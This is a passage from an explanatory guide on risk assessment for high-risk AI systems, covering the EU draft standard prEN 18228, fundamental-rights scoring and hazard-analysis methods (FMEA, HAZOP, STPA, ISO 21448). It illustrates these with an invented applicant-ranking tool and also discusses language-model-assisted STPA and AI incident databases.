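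The team next lists the product's characteristics that could contribute to a risk. The ranking tool accepts any text and returns a precise-looking number. It also predicts how long someone will stay, not how well they will work. This list helps the team find hazards in unplanned uses because the characteristics stay the same when the purpose changes.

The team then identifies hazards, hazardous situations and the risk scenarios that connect them. The draft defines a risk scenario as the events leading from a source of harm to people's exposure to it. The team records each scenario as a row in a hazard log.

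At this point the provider also has to work out who is exposed. The draft's notes on vulnerable groups include people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood and people in temporary circumstances such as job loss. Most of the people a warehouse hiring tool scores could fit that description. If the provider's file covers vulnerable people only in a short paragraph at the end, the provider has probably misjudged who its product affects.

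The next step is to estimate the risk. Under the draft, the probability of harm depends partly on people's chances of avoiding or limiting it. Harm is more likely, for example, if an employee never learns about a score and so can't contest it.

The estimate also needs a unit. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the same harm can look improbable per interaction and almost certain per year. Suppose the ranking tool wrongly denies someone an interview once in 10,000 applications. If it scores 200,000 applications a year, that is 20 people a year. A provider that wants a small number will report the rate per application, so the plan should fix the unit beforehand. The record for each estimate contains the unit, the source and how unsure the team is.

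Evaluation means comparing each estimate with its criterion. Each row of the log then records the decision and the name of the person who made it.

### Testing, controls and release

The draft defines a test plan as a written document in the file that sets out the objectives, means and schedule of testing. The file should also contain the test reports, including those for failed tests. The draft defines testing in real-world conditions as testing for the intended purpose in the intended context, so a pilot at a customer's site will not cover other uses and settings. For example, after a successful pilot with recruiters, the provider still needs separate tests for managers who are choosing whom to dismiss.

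If a risk is too high, the provider has to reduce it. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an explanation by the German engineering association, describes three levels of control in order of preference:

- a design that is safe in itself, such as a tool that cannot score current staff;
- protective measures, such as an alert when one user uploads 100 old applications at once;
- information and training, such as a warning in the instructions.

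Providers are often tempted to start with a warning rather than a safer design, because a warning costs almost nothing. They should therefore record in the file why a safer design was not feasible. Each control also needs two records, one showing that it exists and one showing that it works. Any new risks that a control creates get their own rows in the log.

The draft has a separate step for the overall residual risk, with its own criteria, because risks that are acceptable individually can add up. For example, three hazards might each cut the chance of an interview by 10% for people who have had a long illness. If all three affect the same person and act independently, that person's chance falls by 27% (1 − 0.9³). The provider would miss this if it only checked each hazard separately, so it should assess the combined remaining risk for each group of people. VDE says the provider may not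 put the system on the market if the overall risk is unacceptable. If it is acceptable, the instructions must disclose the remaining risk.

A review before release then checks whether the team followed the plan, and produces a signed report and a decision to release, delay or withdraw the product. The draft's last step, gathering information, applies both before and after release. The sources might be incidents with similar products or interviews with customers before release, and complaints and usage logs afterwards. The file should list each source, who reads it and how often, and which findings would reopen the assessment.

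### Scoring harm to fundamental rights

Safety standards originally dealt with injuries, which people can count. prEN 18228 must also cover fundamental rights. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that no other EU product standard of its kind does so, which makes it hard for assessment bodies to judge conformity.

The draft's solution is to count any interference with a fundamental right as harm. CEN-CENELEC defines interference as "impairment of the protection provided" and notes that the affected person need not suffer any loss or even know about the interference. Covert surveillance, for example, can interfere with the privacy of someone who never finds out.

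Under this definition, the usual formula for risk often adds little. Suppose a firm secretly runs its employees' old applications through the ranking tool to choose whom to dismiss. Doing so interferes with the data protection rights of every employee scored, so the probability of harm is 1. The assessor then only has to decide how serious the interference is and whether the law allows it.

The criterion for acceptable risk depends on the right. The draft separates absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which others may lawfully limit under certain conditions. The ban on torture is absolute, so no probability of violating it is acceptable. For privacy, a qualified right, the criterion is a set of legal conditions instead of a number. The draft also identifies rights that private companies have a special duty to protect, for example under discrimination and data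 protection laws. Those rights matter most for a hiring tool. An annex gives guidance on assessing a right's scope, strength and character, and the extent of any interference with it.

According to Gasiola and colleagues, some legal scholars object to scoring rights at all because they consider it contradictory to measure the value of a fundamental right. A right limits what others may do to a person, and a job applicant who suffers discrimination gains nothing when the hiring tool saves recruiters time. Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts already measure how serious an interference with a right is when they decide whether it is proportionate. This shows that people can rank interferences, but not that a provider can do so fairly before release, when it is judging its own product and has not heard from the person affected.

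Effects on fundamental rights also have no natural unit of measurement. When the European Commission prepared the AI Act, it concluded that it could not express them in money. Courts do award damages for violations, and in *Bindl v Commission* an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. But such awards compensate people for past violations and do not set a price at which further violations are allowed.

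Many researchers therefore prefer ordinal scales, which rank harms without measuring how far apart they are. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue for these scales in *AI Harmonics*, partly because exact scores are unreliable. Curators of a public incident database often gave the same incident different severity ratings. In the paper's experiments, the ranking of harms stayed stable when noise was added to the ratings. People can still disagree about the order, and the file should record that disagreement instead of averaging the rankings.

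They also rule out the common practice of rating severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. Suppose harm A has severity 5 and likelihood 2, which gives 10, and harm B has severity 3 and likelihood 4, which gives 12, so B seems worse. If the five severity grades are instead labelled 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, their order stays the same, but A scores 32 and B scores 16, so the choice of labels has reversed the ranking.

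Multiplying severity by probability also makes a terrible but unlikely harm look mild. Gasiola and colleagues prefer to assess severity first and to estimate probability only for harms that are serious enough. They warn that a provider could lower its risk score by collecting less data, since a harm it has never observed can be assigned a probability of zero. To prevent this, they would require estimates under several interpretations of probability.

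These replies justify using scores to decide what to work on first, but not using a low score to approve an interference that the law forbids. A provider should check the legal conditions before it ranks anything, and a row that fails them stays unacceptable whatever its probability.

### What ISO/IEC 42005 and the NIST framework add

ISO/IEC 42005 is an international standard on assessing how an AI system affects people and societies. It offers guidance rather than requirements, and is also meant for organisations that only use AI, such as the warehouse firms. Its template, as listed in Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2025), has separate fields for intended uses, unintended uses and the deployment environment.

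This helps with unplanned uses because an empty field labelled "unintended uses" is easier to notice than a missing paragraph in a long risk analysis. The field for the deployment environment covers geographical area and languages. If the ranking tool's provider had entered "one country, one language" there, the sale to a firm with applicants who write in another language would have contradicted the file.

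The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025) ties foreseeable misuse to the "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". The landlord using somebody else's login is not an intended user, so this definition would exclude that misuse, though the AI Act's definition can include it. The "unintended uses" field is broader and would cover it.

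The standard also lists changes that should make an organisation consider a new assessment, including new users, new data, a different operating environment, and locations or sectors in which the organisation expects to operate. The reassessment should come before the change, so a sales department that plans to enter a new country would have to tell the assessors first.

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In the map function, an organisation establishes what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect, before it measures anything. The main benefit of mapping early is that a team can still decide not to build the product, because by the time it has test results it has usually spent the money.

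*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) criticises process frameworks of this type for guiding how an organisation manages risk without specifying which risks to manage or what testing should reveal about the system. The criticism is fair and also applies to much of prEN 18228. A provider can complete every step and still have a dangerous product if the hazard log is poor.

Unlike these documents, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has safety commitments that concern systemic risks (large-scale harms from the most capable models) rather than the intended purpose of a single product.

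### How assessments fail on paper

Some files have every section but contain almost no useful information, often because the hazard list was copied from somewhere else. Vei and colleagues argue that predefined checklists miss new and unforeseen harms, yet teams will be tempted to paste in the table of example hazards from the draft standard's annex. A reviewer can test for a copied list by covering the product's name and checking whether the hazards could belong to almost any AI product, as "bias", "lack of transparency" and "data breach" could. Generic lists are more useful at the end, to check whether the team forgot something.

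A provider may write its criteria after seeing the results. For example, it might measure a ratio of 82% and then set the limit at 80%. Only the dates distinguish the resulting document from an honest one, so a reviewer should compare the approval date of the criteria with the date of the first test report. If a provider changes a criterion for a good reason, such as a new law, it should keep the old version and the reason in the file.

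Many teams also include no one from where the product is used. Engineers may not know that three shift managers share one login, or that recruiters print the ranking and throw away the second page. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 suggests involving sales and operations staff and labour representatives. prEN 18228 recognises "proxies", such as advocacy groups, for affected people who are hard to reach. These people can also help rate severity. A December 2025 guide by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights recommends this for assessments by organisations that deploy AI, as ETUC notes.

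Finally, a risk may have no named owner. When monitoring is assigned only to "the product team", usually nobody does it. The EU's code for general-purpose models separates four responsibilities, which DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code also requires providers to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company with 15 employees can't staff four departments, but it can name one person to own a risk and another to check the work. The owner needs the authority to delay a release.

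### The file for the applicant-ranking tool

The invented ranking tool's file could have this table of contents:

1. Plan: product version, uses in scope, methods and timetable
2. Roles: names, qualifications and who can stop the release
3. Criteria for acceptable risk, with evidence and approval date
4. Intended purpose, and a check of all sales texts against it
5. Foreseeable misuse, and uses left out with reasons
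6. Characteristics of the tool that could contribute to harm
7. Hazard log
8. Estimates, including interviews at 20 of the 60 customer firms
9. Test plan and all test reports
10. Controls, with evidence that each one works
11. Overall residual risk for each group, including minors and people with gaps in their CVs
12. Comments from applicants and labour representatives, with replies
13. Review before release and the signed decision
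14. Sources of information before and after release, who reads them, and what reopens the assessment

One row of the hazard log concerns the firm that uses scores to choose staff for redundancy. All names and numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Choosing staff for redundancy (reasonably foreseeable misuse) |
| Characteristic | The tool scores any application, however old |
| Hazard | A low score may reflect a past illness and not the person's work |
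| Risk scenario | A manager uploads the staff's old applications and sorts them by score |
| Hazardous situation | An employee with an illness gap is near the bottom of the list when the manager decides |
| Harm | Loss of livelihood; interference with the right to non-discrimination |
| Severity | Highest of four grades |
| Estimate without controls | 3 people a year. One of 20 firms interviewed had done this, so about 3 of 60 would. Each scores 100 staff and dismisses 10, one of them because of an illness gap |
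| Criterion, approved 2 March 2027 | No function for scoring current staff; testers acting as managers get scores in at most 2 of 50 attempts |
| First control and test, 14 April | The tool accepts only applications for an open vacancy. Testers succeeded in 9 of 50 attempts by creating a fake vacancy. Not accepted |
| Second control and test, 12 May | The tool also rejects application forms more than 90 days old. Testers succeeded in 1 of 50 attempts. Accepted |
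| Residual risk | About 0.06 people a year; stated in the instructions |
| New risk from the control | Returning applicants must fill in a new form (see row 15) |
| Owner and checker | A. Novak, head of product; checked by L. Brandt, legal |
| Reopen if | A customer asks about scoring staff, or the tool gains a bulk upload |

The residual figure, 3 people multiplied by the 2% of attempts that succeeded, is uncertain. With only 50 attempts, the true success rate could be around 10%, which would mean 0.3 people a year. The calculation also assumes that real managers try no harder than the testers did, but a manager who has to cut ten jobs by Friday might retype the applications.

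## Deriving hazards from the product's design and surroundings

Some of the hazards in a hazard log come from past incidents and from the people who do the work. A provider can find many others before anyone uses the product, by working through its design and the people and systems around it. Safety engineers developed several methods for this while working on chemical plants, aircraft and cars. Each method starts from a different description of the product, so each reveals different unplanned uses and settings.

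### Why checking each part for failure isn't enough

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used since the 1940s, starts from a list of the product's parts. For each part, the engineer works out how it could fail and what the failure would do to the rest of it. In the invented applicant-ranking tool, the file reader could skip the second page of a CV, or the database could attach a score to the wrong applicant. FMEA is a good way to find faults like these.

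But FMEA would not find the redundancy use, because no part of the tool fails. When a manager runs the staff's old applications through it, employees lose their jobs even though the reader reads every page, the model returns the score its developers trained it to return, and each score appears next to the right name.

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) gives an example from the coast of Washington state, where a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The device worked as intended, but its designers hadn't thought about customers taking the cars on ferries. When the ferries moved, the device disabled the parked cars, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

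Slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, distinguish between products that are unreliable but not unsafe and those that are unsafe but not unreliable. A tool for ranking job applications that crashes every week is unreliable but fairly safe, since recruiters then read the applications in the order they arrived. If the tool instead runs without fault but gives an applicant the same low score every time because illness left a gap in their work history, it is reliable but unsafe.

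Checking parts separately also misses harm that comes from how they combine. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analyses a planned Dutch system that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis. Even if an audit of the model alone found its accuracy acceptable, a doctor who trusts the alarm too much or misreads it could still make the wrong diagnosis.

### HAZOP: departures from the intended use

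HAZOP, short for hazard and operability, dates from the 1970s and is common in industries such as chemicals. A team starts from what each part of a process should do, then combines each parameter, such as temperature or flow, with a fixed list of guide words. "Temperature" and "more" give overheating, while "flow" and "reverse" give liquid running back up the pipe. For each departure from the intended behaviour that makes sense, the team records possible causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any further action needed.

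*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) lists eleven guide words adapted from the international standard IEC 61882: "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse", "other than", "early", "late", "before" and "after". "Other than" means that something quite different happens instead of what the designers intended. "As well as" means that what they intended happens along with something else.

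According to *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), HAZOP assumes that problems arise only from deviations from the intended design. This is a weakness when the intended design is itself harmful. For example, a HAZOP team would not ask whether anyone should predict from a CV how long a person will stay in a job. The assumption is less of a problem for unplanned uses, which by definition depart from the intended purpose. The team can analyse deviations from the provider's purpose statement instead of from a design for pipes and valves.

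Guiochet similarly applied the guide words to robots that work close to people, using the conditions for each task. One robot helps frail patients stand up, and it must be in front of the patient before it does so. Applying "no" to this condition gives a case in which the robot is out of position and the patient tries to stand and falls. The task had nine conditions and six applicable guide words, so the analyst had 54 departures to consider.

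In each of three robot projects, analysts went through about 300 departures of this kind, plus between 676 and 2,196 from the messages that people and robots exchange. Each study produced a list of 16 to 28 hazards and took less than half a person-month. For the robot that helps patients stand, the analyst found every hazard that an earlier workshop had found, as well as new ones, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. This is encouraging, but Guiochet's own laboratory trained the analysts and made the comparison, and nobody knows how many hazards both approaches missed.

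When the analyst of a factory robot applied the guide words to task conditions, "no" and "other than" produced 134 of the 179 departures that made sense, and "late" produced three. A team with only an afternoon should probably start with "no" and "other than".

### HAZOP on the applicant-ranking tool

The better of the two purpose statements for the invented tool has six elements: the users, the people they score, the input, the output, the decision it supports, and the condition that recruiters also read applications with low scores. Six elements and eleven guide words give 66 combinations. Many make no sense, since a recruiter has no reverse, and others are harmless. These are some of the rest:

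| Element of the purpose | Guide word | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Decision: which applications to read first | Other than | A manager uses the scores to choose staff for redundancy |
| Users: recruiters | More | Twelve shift managers share one recruiter's login |
| People: applicants for an open job | Early | A recruiter scores CVs from a job site before those people have applied |
| Input: form and CV | As well as | A recruiter pastes in interview notes that mention an applicant's back pain |
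| Input: form and CV | Part of | A school leaver leaves the work history empty |
| Output: likelihood of staying six months | Reverse | A firm picks the people most likely to leave, so that few of them earn a long-service rise |
| Output: likelihood of staying six months | Late | A firm reuses a two-year-old score when somebody applies again |
| Condition: recruiters also read low-scored applications | No | Nobody opens them |

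The redundancy use comes up in the first row, although no incident had suggested it. The analyst only had to ask what decision, other than the one the tool supports, somebody might make with the same list. The team then checks which departures are reasonably foreseeable and enters those in the hazard log.

Free brainstorming tends to miss uses like the one in the "reverse" row, because people who have spent a year building a tool to find workers who stay don't naturally think of a customer who wants the opposite.

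"Other than" requires the team to replace the decision with another one but doesn't specify which, so the possible answers are endless. A team that writes down "redundancy" and moves on may never consider promotion, shift allocation or pay. It helps to require at least five answers for each "other than", from people with different jobs.

The last row describes recruiters who stop reading low-ranked applications. HAZOP produces this row only because the provider's purpose statement includes the condition that recruiters read them. The vaguer statement has no such condition to negate. Even with the more specific statement, the row doesn't show why recruiters would stop or whether anyone would notice.

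### STPA: who controls what, and what they find out

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from control, meaning who or what can influence whom and what they find out about the result. It builds on an accident model by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which accidents come from inadequate control and broken parts are only one cause. Leveson and Thomas describe four steps:

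1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. A loss is damage to anything that the people involved value. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst conditions, which is close to what prEN 18228 calls a hazardous situation.
2. Draw the control structure. It shows each controller (a person, an organisation or a piece of software), the actions by which it controls something else, and the feedback it gets.
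3. Test each action for four ways of being unsafe. The controller fails to take it when it is needed, takes it when it does harm, takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or continues too long.
4. Write scenarios that explain why each unsafe action might happen.

The fourth step is the most useful for AI products. Every controller acts on a picture of the situation, which can be wrong because feedback is false, late or missing, or because the controller ignores it. The handbook says these causes must be kept separate from the unsafe actions identified in the third step. Here, the unsafe action is a recruiter rejecting an application nobody has read. The recruiter's belief that low scores mean bad workers is a possible cause and belongs in a scenario. An analyst who mixes the two can easily miss other causes.

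Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems (the sepsis alarm, an insulin pump that learns doses, and image generators for storyboards) and found that its steps still applied, with some changes. One change concerns who is in control. A warning system is only an aid as long as doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on every alarm, the software controls the doctors and the diagram should show it above them. Another change adds scenarios in which the system is updated, retrained or used more widely and the safeguards don't keep up.

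There is some evidence that the effort is worthwhile. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. According to Google, the defects they found had contributed to at least four major incidents, which an earlier analysis would probably have prevented. However, incidents look more preventable in hindsight, and the pilot was about outages, not harm to people.

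### STPA on the applicant-ranking tool

The invented tool's provider wants to prevent two losses: a suitable person loses the chance of a job, and someone suffers discrimination. One hazard leads to both: the firm rejects applicants whose applications nobody has read. The control structure, in table form, looks like this:

| Controller | Control action | Feedback | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
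| Provider | Trains and updates the tool, writes the instructions | Contract renewals, and how long new employees stay | How people without an interview would have done |
| HR manager | Gives recruiters five days to fill a vacancy | How fast they fill it | How many applications they opened |
| Tool | Sets the order of the list | None during hiring | Where the recruiter stopped reading |
| Recruiter | Reads applications, invites and rejects people | How the people they interviewed turn out | How the people they rejected would have turned out |

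The last column already suggests the problem, because nobody in the system hears anything about the people at the bottom of the list. The analyst then tests the recruiter's action of reading the applications for a vacancy:

- Not taken: the recruiter invites the top ten without reading anything.
- Taken and harmful: the recruiter reads a weak-looking application with its score of 23 displayed beside it.
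- Too late: the recruiter opens the low-ranked applications after filling all the interview slots.
- Stopped too soon: the recruiter reads the first 20 of 300 applications and rejects the rest.

The scenarios for the last of these explain why it could go on for years. The recruiter may think the score measures how good a worker is. The HR manager rewards speed, so a recruiter who stops at 20 looks better than one who reads everything. The recruiter's experience also seems to confirm the ranking. Suppose that 30 of the 300 applicants would do the job well and 12 of them are in the top 20. The firm fills its six vacancies from those 12 and is happy with the tool, but nobody has read the applications from the other 18.

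In another scenario, the provider retrains the tool on people its customers have hired. Nearly all of them come from the top of earlier lists, so the new data contain little evidence that could correct the tool's low scores for people with illness gaps. FMEA would identify no failure here, because the model works, the recruiter meets the deadline and the provider updates the product responsibly.

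The analyst turns the unsafe action into a requirement, for example that a recruiter must open every application before the firm can reject it. Recruiters could meet that requirement by quickly clicking through applications without reading them. A better control supplies the missing feedback by having the tool place five randomly chosen low-scored applications among the first 20, without showing the scores. Some of these applicants get interviews and jobs, and the firm learns how they perform.

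The analyst would probably not have found the redundancy use from the same diagram. Dismissing staff isn't one of the recruiter's actions, so the analyst wouldn't test it for the four ways of being unsafe. They would do so only if the diagram already included a manager who decides on staff cuts and has access to the scores.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes of accidents that FMEA, HAZOP and other older methods found, and more, at lower cost. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, notes that people often consider STPA a superset of reliability-based methods. Leveson and Thomas are promoting their own method, but their claim is plausible for causes within the system that the analyst has modelled, which often does not include unplanned uses.

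The two methods work best in sequence. A team can use HAZOP on the purpose statement to list uses, then apply STPA to the few that could do serious harm. For redundancies, STPA would immediately show that the manager gets no feedback from the employee.

### ISO 21448: known and unknown scenarios

Carmakers have a standard, ISO 21448, for harm from systems that work as designed. Published in 2022, it covers the "safety of the intended functionality", while an older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor. Engineers following ISO 21448 look for situations that the design can't handle even though every part works, such as when a camera fails to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. They also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car steers so well.

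The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know them and whether they are hazardous. Applied to the invented ranking tool before its first sale abroad, the four areas could contain the following:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An application in the main language from someone with a steady work history | A gap in the CV because of illness |
| Unknown | A CV with a photograph, which the tool ignores, though nobody has checked | An application in another language |

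For known hazardous scenarios, developers change the design or restrict the product's use until the risk is acceptable. They search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving in varied conditions. Each one they find becomes a known scenario, which they handle the same way. They release the vehicle when they can argue that the remaining risk from both known and unknown scenarios is acceptably small, which requires estimating what they have not found.

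The search is manageable partly because developers first state the conditions the system is designed for, known as its operational design domain. An automated driving system might be limited to motorways, dry weather and speeds below 60 km/h. The developers have to explore only those conditions thoroughly, but the vehicle must also detect when it is about to leave them. It must then hand over to the driver or stop safely.

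The ranking tool's provider could list its operating conditions in the same way: warehouse jobs in one country, forms and CVs in the main language, forms no more than 90 days old, and between 20 and 500 applications per vacancy (these limits are also invented). These conditions are more useful than a general warning because software can check nearly all of them. A language detector costs little and would have stopped the tool from scoring the foreign firm's applicants, regardless of what the sales department had promised.

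Specifying operating conditions works less well for new purposes than for new settings. A car can measure rain and its own speed, but a tool that sorts job applications can't detect why somebody is using it. A manager who retypes the applications of existing staff as new ones would meet every operating condition, even though the purpose has changed. The uses of software also change faster than roads do, so unknown scenarios may appear faster than a chatbot's provider can explore them. It is hard to state operating conditions at all for an assistant that accepts any request, except for particular functions such as drafting emails or summarising medical records.

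### Language models as assistants for STPA

STPA's main practical problem is the amount of work it takes. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions (one of each of the four types per control action) and 320 loss scenarios. Few software companies will write these by hand, and several research groups have tried using a language model to write them.

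Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to analyse an assistant that recommends hiking trails. They widened STPA's usual scope to include people the product affects indirectly, such as local businesses. The analysis covered 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Going through all the losses with the model took a few minutes and cost under $2. They then merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help. One hazard they would not have anticipated themselves was that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions.

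The speed is impressive, but it leaves work for a later stage. The model suggested 10 to 15 controls for each hazard, and Hong and colleagues analysed only three of the 50 hazards further: poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and users' inability to withdraw consent. They left out dangerous trails. The paper is an illustration, not a finished assessment, but a busy team could easily make the same choice. Under the handbook's rules, a missing dashboard is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. The researchers did not count what the model missed, and they warn against relying on it for the whole analysis.

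Raeisdanaei and colleagues checked their output more formally. They gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's braking system, with losses, hazards and examples from the STPA handbook, and had it write 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA then rated each item, in shuffled order. They judged 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless and five incorrect, and they judged 49 of the scenarios correct and useful.

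The second figure is hard to believe. The handbook's list of hazards includes examples from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those examples. One was a communication error that prevents a satellite from collecting scientific data, which is irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes. The raters passed all 22. The paper defends this on the grounds that a scenario need not belong to a particular unsafe action, but it should at least belong to the system. Counting those 22 as failures lowers the success rate from 98% to 54%, close to the rates of about half or less that the paper reports from two earlier studies. Apparently, people miss many errors when they review a long list of fluent sentences.

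The model did better at checking links between items. Across 75 pairs of hazards and losses from five example systems, it found every link marked in the handbook and at least one that had been left out by mistake. It also suggested some false links, but a person can reject those quickly. Raeisdanaei and colleagues did not measure the time saved or the hazards missed, and they acknowledge that GPT-4o's training data may have included the public handbook.

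Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built more of the checking into the software. Their program creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or justify leaving it empty, so it can't skip one by accident. Eight automatic checks then look for faults such as vague wording, missing links and unverified standards. The program can also compare several models' analyses. If errors remain, it blocks the PDF report unless an engineer justifies an override in writing.

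This group also came closest to measuring what a model misses. It had drawn up 29 principles for safe tools of this kind, such as keeping a log of every request to the model. The researchers then had the program analyse its own design and counted how many of the principles reappeared. The count was 26 with two of Anthropic's Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4, but only 15 with a weaker pair. The two 2025 studies used GPT-4o, which is far behind current models, so their error rates are probably higher than current models would produce.

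The count is also imperfect because the researchers looked for set wording, so a principle expressed in other words could be counted as missed. Their results agreed only modestly with those of a language model acting as judge. Differences in wording also affect comparisons between models. An early version of the program reported complete disagreement whenever two models gave the same controller different names. Matching by shared words was better but still missed many paraphrases. A percentage of agreement between two models therefore means little, though a second model is still useful for finding more hazards.

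The slots guarantee completeness only for what the control structure includes, and in this program the model draws that structure. If it leaves out the manager who plans redundancies, there are no slots for that manager's actions, and all eight checks can still pass. It makes sense for people who know the workplace to draw the diagram and for the model to fill in the slots. The team can also test the model by withholding a few known hazards, such as the recruiters who stop at 20, and seeing whether it finds them.

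### The analyst's imagination and the boundary

A fair objection to all these methods is that they find only what the analyst can imagine. A guide word can prompt someone to think of the redundancy use, but that person still has to come up with it. Developers of the methods largely agree. Guiochet writes that a HAZOP study depends heavily on the analyst's ability and the team's interactions, and that no single technique finds every hazard. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but an analyst using them can still miss an action, or a context in which an action does harm.

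The choice of system boundary matters even more. Leveson and Thomas describe a system as "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and advise engineers to include the parts they have some control over. This is practical, since there is little point in writing requirements for things engineers can't control. But a company that reads the advice narrowly will draw the boundary around its own software and leave out everything its customers do. Rismani and colleagues point out that analysts can choose whether to include social factors in an STPA.

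A boundary can also be too wide. Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary for an image generator, because nobody could tell which hazards were controllable within it. They instead drew the boundary around making and publishing one kind of output, such as a storyboard. This let them identify the people who write the prompts, set the filters and decide to publish, each of whom could do something differently. A general-purpose assistant needs several boundaries, one for each use that could cause serious harm.

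The analyst should consider more of the product's surroundings when listing losses than when choosing controls. The handbook allows losses to depend on things the designers can't influence, such as the wind around a nuclear plant. The ranking tool's provider should therefore list lost livelihoods among the losses and then check which of its own choices affect them.

The simplest way to make the result depend less on one person is to have two or more people with different backgrounds list hazards separately and then compare their lists, as Rismani and colleagues suggest. If two people each find 60% of the hazards and their oversights are unrelated, together they find 84% (1 − 0.4²). Two engineers from the same team will find fewer because they tend to overlook the same things, so adding a former recruiter helps more than adding a third engineer.

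Guiochet's analysts also listed their assumptions for experts to confirm or correct. "Recruiters read the whole list" is such an assumption, and calling five warehouse firms would test it. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a fixed structure for loss scenarios, partly so that reviewers can see gaps. The structure doesn't make analysts more imaginative, but a reviewer who took no part in the analysis can notice an empty cell more easily than an omission from a free-form list.

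If the ranking tool's provider widens its boundary from the recruiter's screen to everyone who can see or export a score, the diagram will also include the shift managers who share a login, the AI agent that sends rejections and the manager who has to cut ten jobs. It will still omit the landlord. Incident records and people outside the company are better sources for a use like that than further work with the guide words.

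## Finding uses and harms through incident records, affected people and language models

A provider that wants ideas from outside its design team can look at what went wrong with other products, ask the people its product will affect, or have a language model make suggestions. Each source misses different things, so it helps to use all of them.

### What incident databases contain

Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database. Editors review the reports and group those about the same event into one numbered incident. The database covers near misses as well as harms. AIAAIC, an independent repository, also covers controversies, so it includes systems that people objected to before anyone could prove harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find news articles and sort them into incidents and hazards.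 This makes the monitor fast and broad, but it involves less human checking.

These collections all depend heavily on news reports, so they miss most harms that the people affected never notice. The records also start from a harm or a complaint, so they omit unplanned uses that haven't yet led to either. News reports seldom include what the provider's instructions allowed, so readers often can't tell whether the provider had planned for the use.

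Assessors can learn from incident databases that something can happen, but not how often, so counting incidents is a poor way to estimate risk. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) drew 346 incidents from AIAAIC for the 18 months to October 2024 and another 1,688 for the following 20 months. The monthly average rose from about 19 to 84, which could reflect more harm, more reporting or more thorough collection. The databases also do not record how many people used a product without trouble.

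### Whether an incident with another product is relevant

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) begins with an incident from August 2020. The pandemic had forced the UK to cancel its A-level exams, and the government used an algorithm to set the grades. The algorithm lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments in England, and poorer students suffered most. After protests, the government withdrew the results.

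The exam-grading algorithm relied on how earlier pupils at the same school had done, so a strong pupil at a weak school could lose a grade because of other people's results. Although the settings differ, the invented tool for ranking warehouse applicants could likewise rank a good applicant lower if it has learned that people from the same temp agency tend to leave early.

To judge whether an incident is relevant to their own product, an assessor can list the conditions that led to it: what the system relied on, what it got wrong, who acted on the output, and why nobody corrected it. The assessor then marks each condition as present, absent or unknown in their product. The unknowns are worth testing. If a safeguard would prevent a similar incident, the assessor should name it, because removing that safeguard would make the incident relevant again.

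### How RiskLens ranks incidents

RiskLens automates the search for relevant incidents. It covers 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new products. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads each description and assigns one value for each of eight features, such as "healthcare" for the application domain. The program then calculates a relevance score for each pair of product and incident:

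relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text × s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for that feature and 0 otherwise, and each β is that feature's weight. The term s is the similarity of the two descriptions, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, with scenarios and suggested safeguards written by a language model.

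The table applies the published weights to the ranking tool and two incidents, the real A-level case and an invented one in which a recruitment chatbot gives applicants the wrong interview time. The matches are also invented.

| Feature | Weight | A-level algorithm | Recruitment chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology type | 1.178 | Match | |
| Application domain | 1.058 | | Match |
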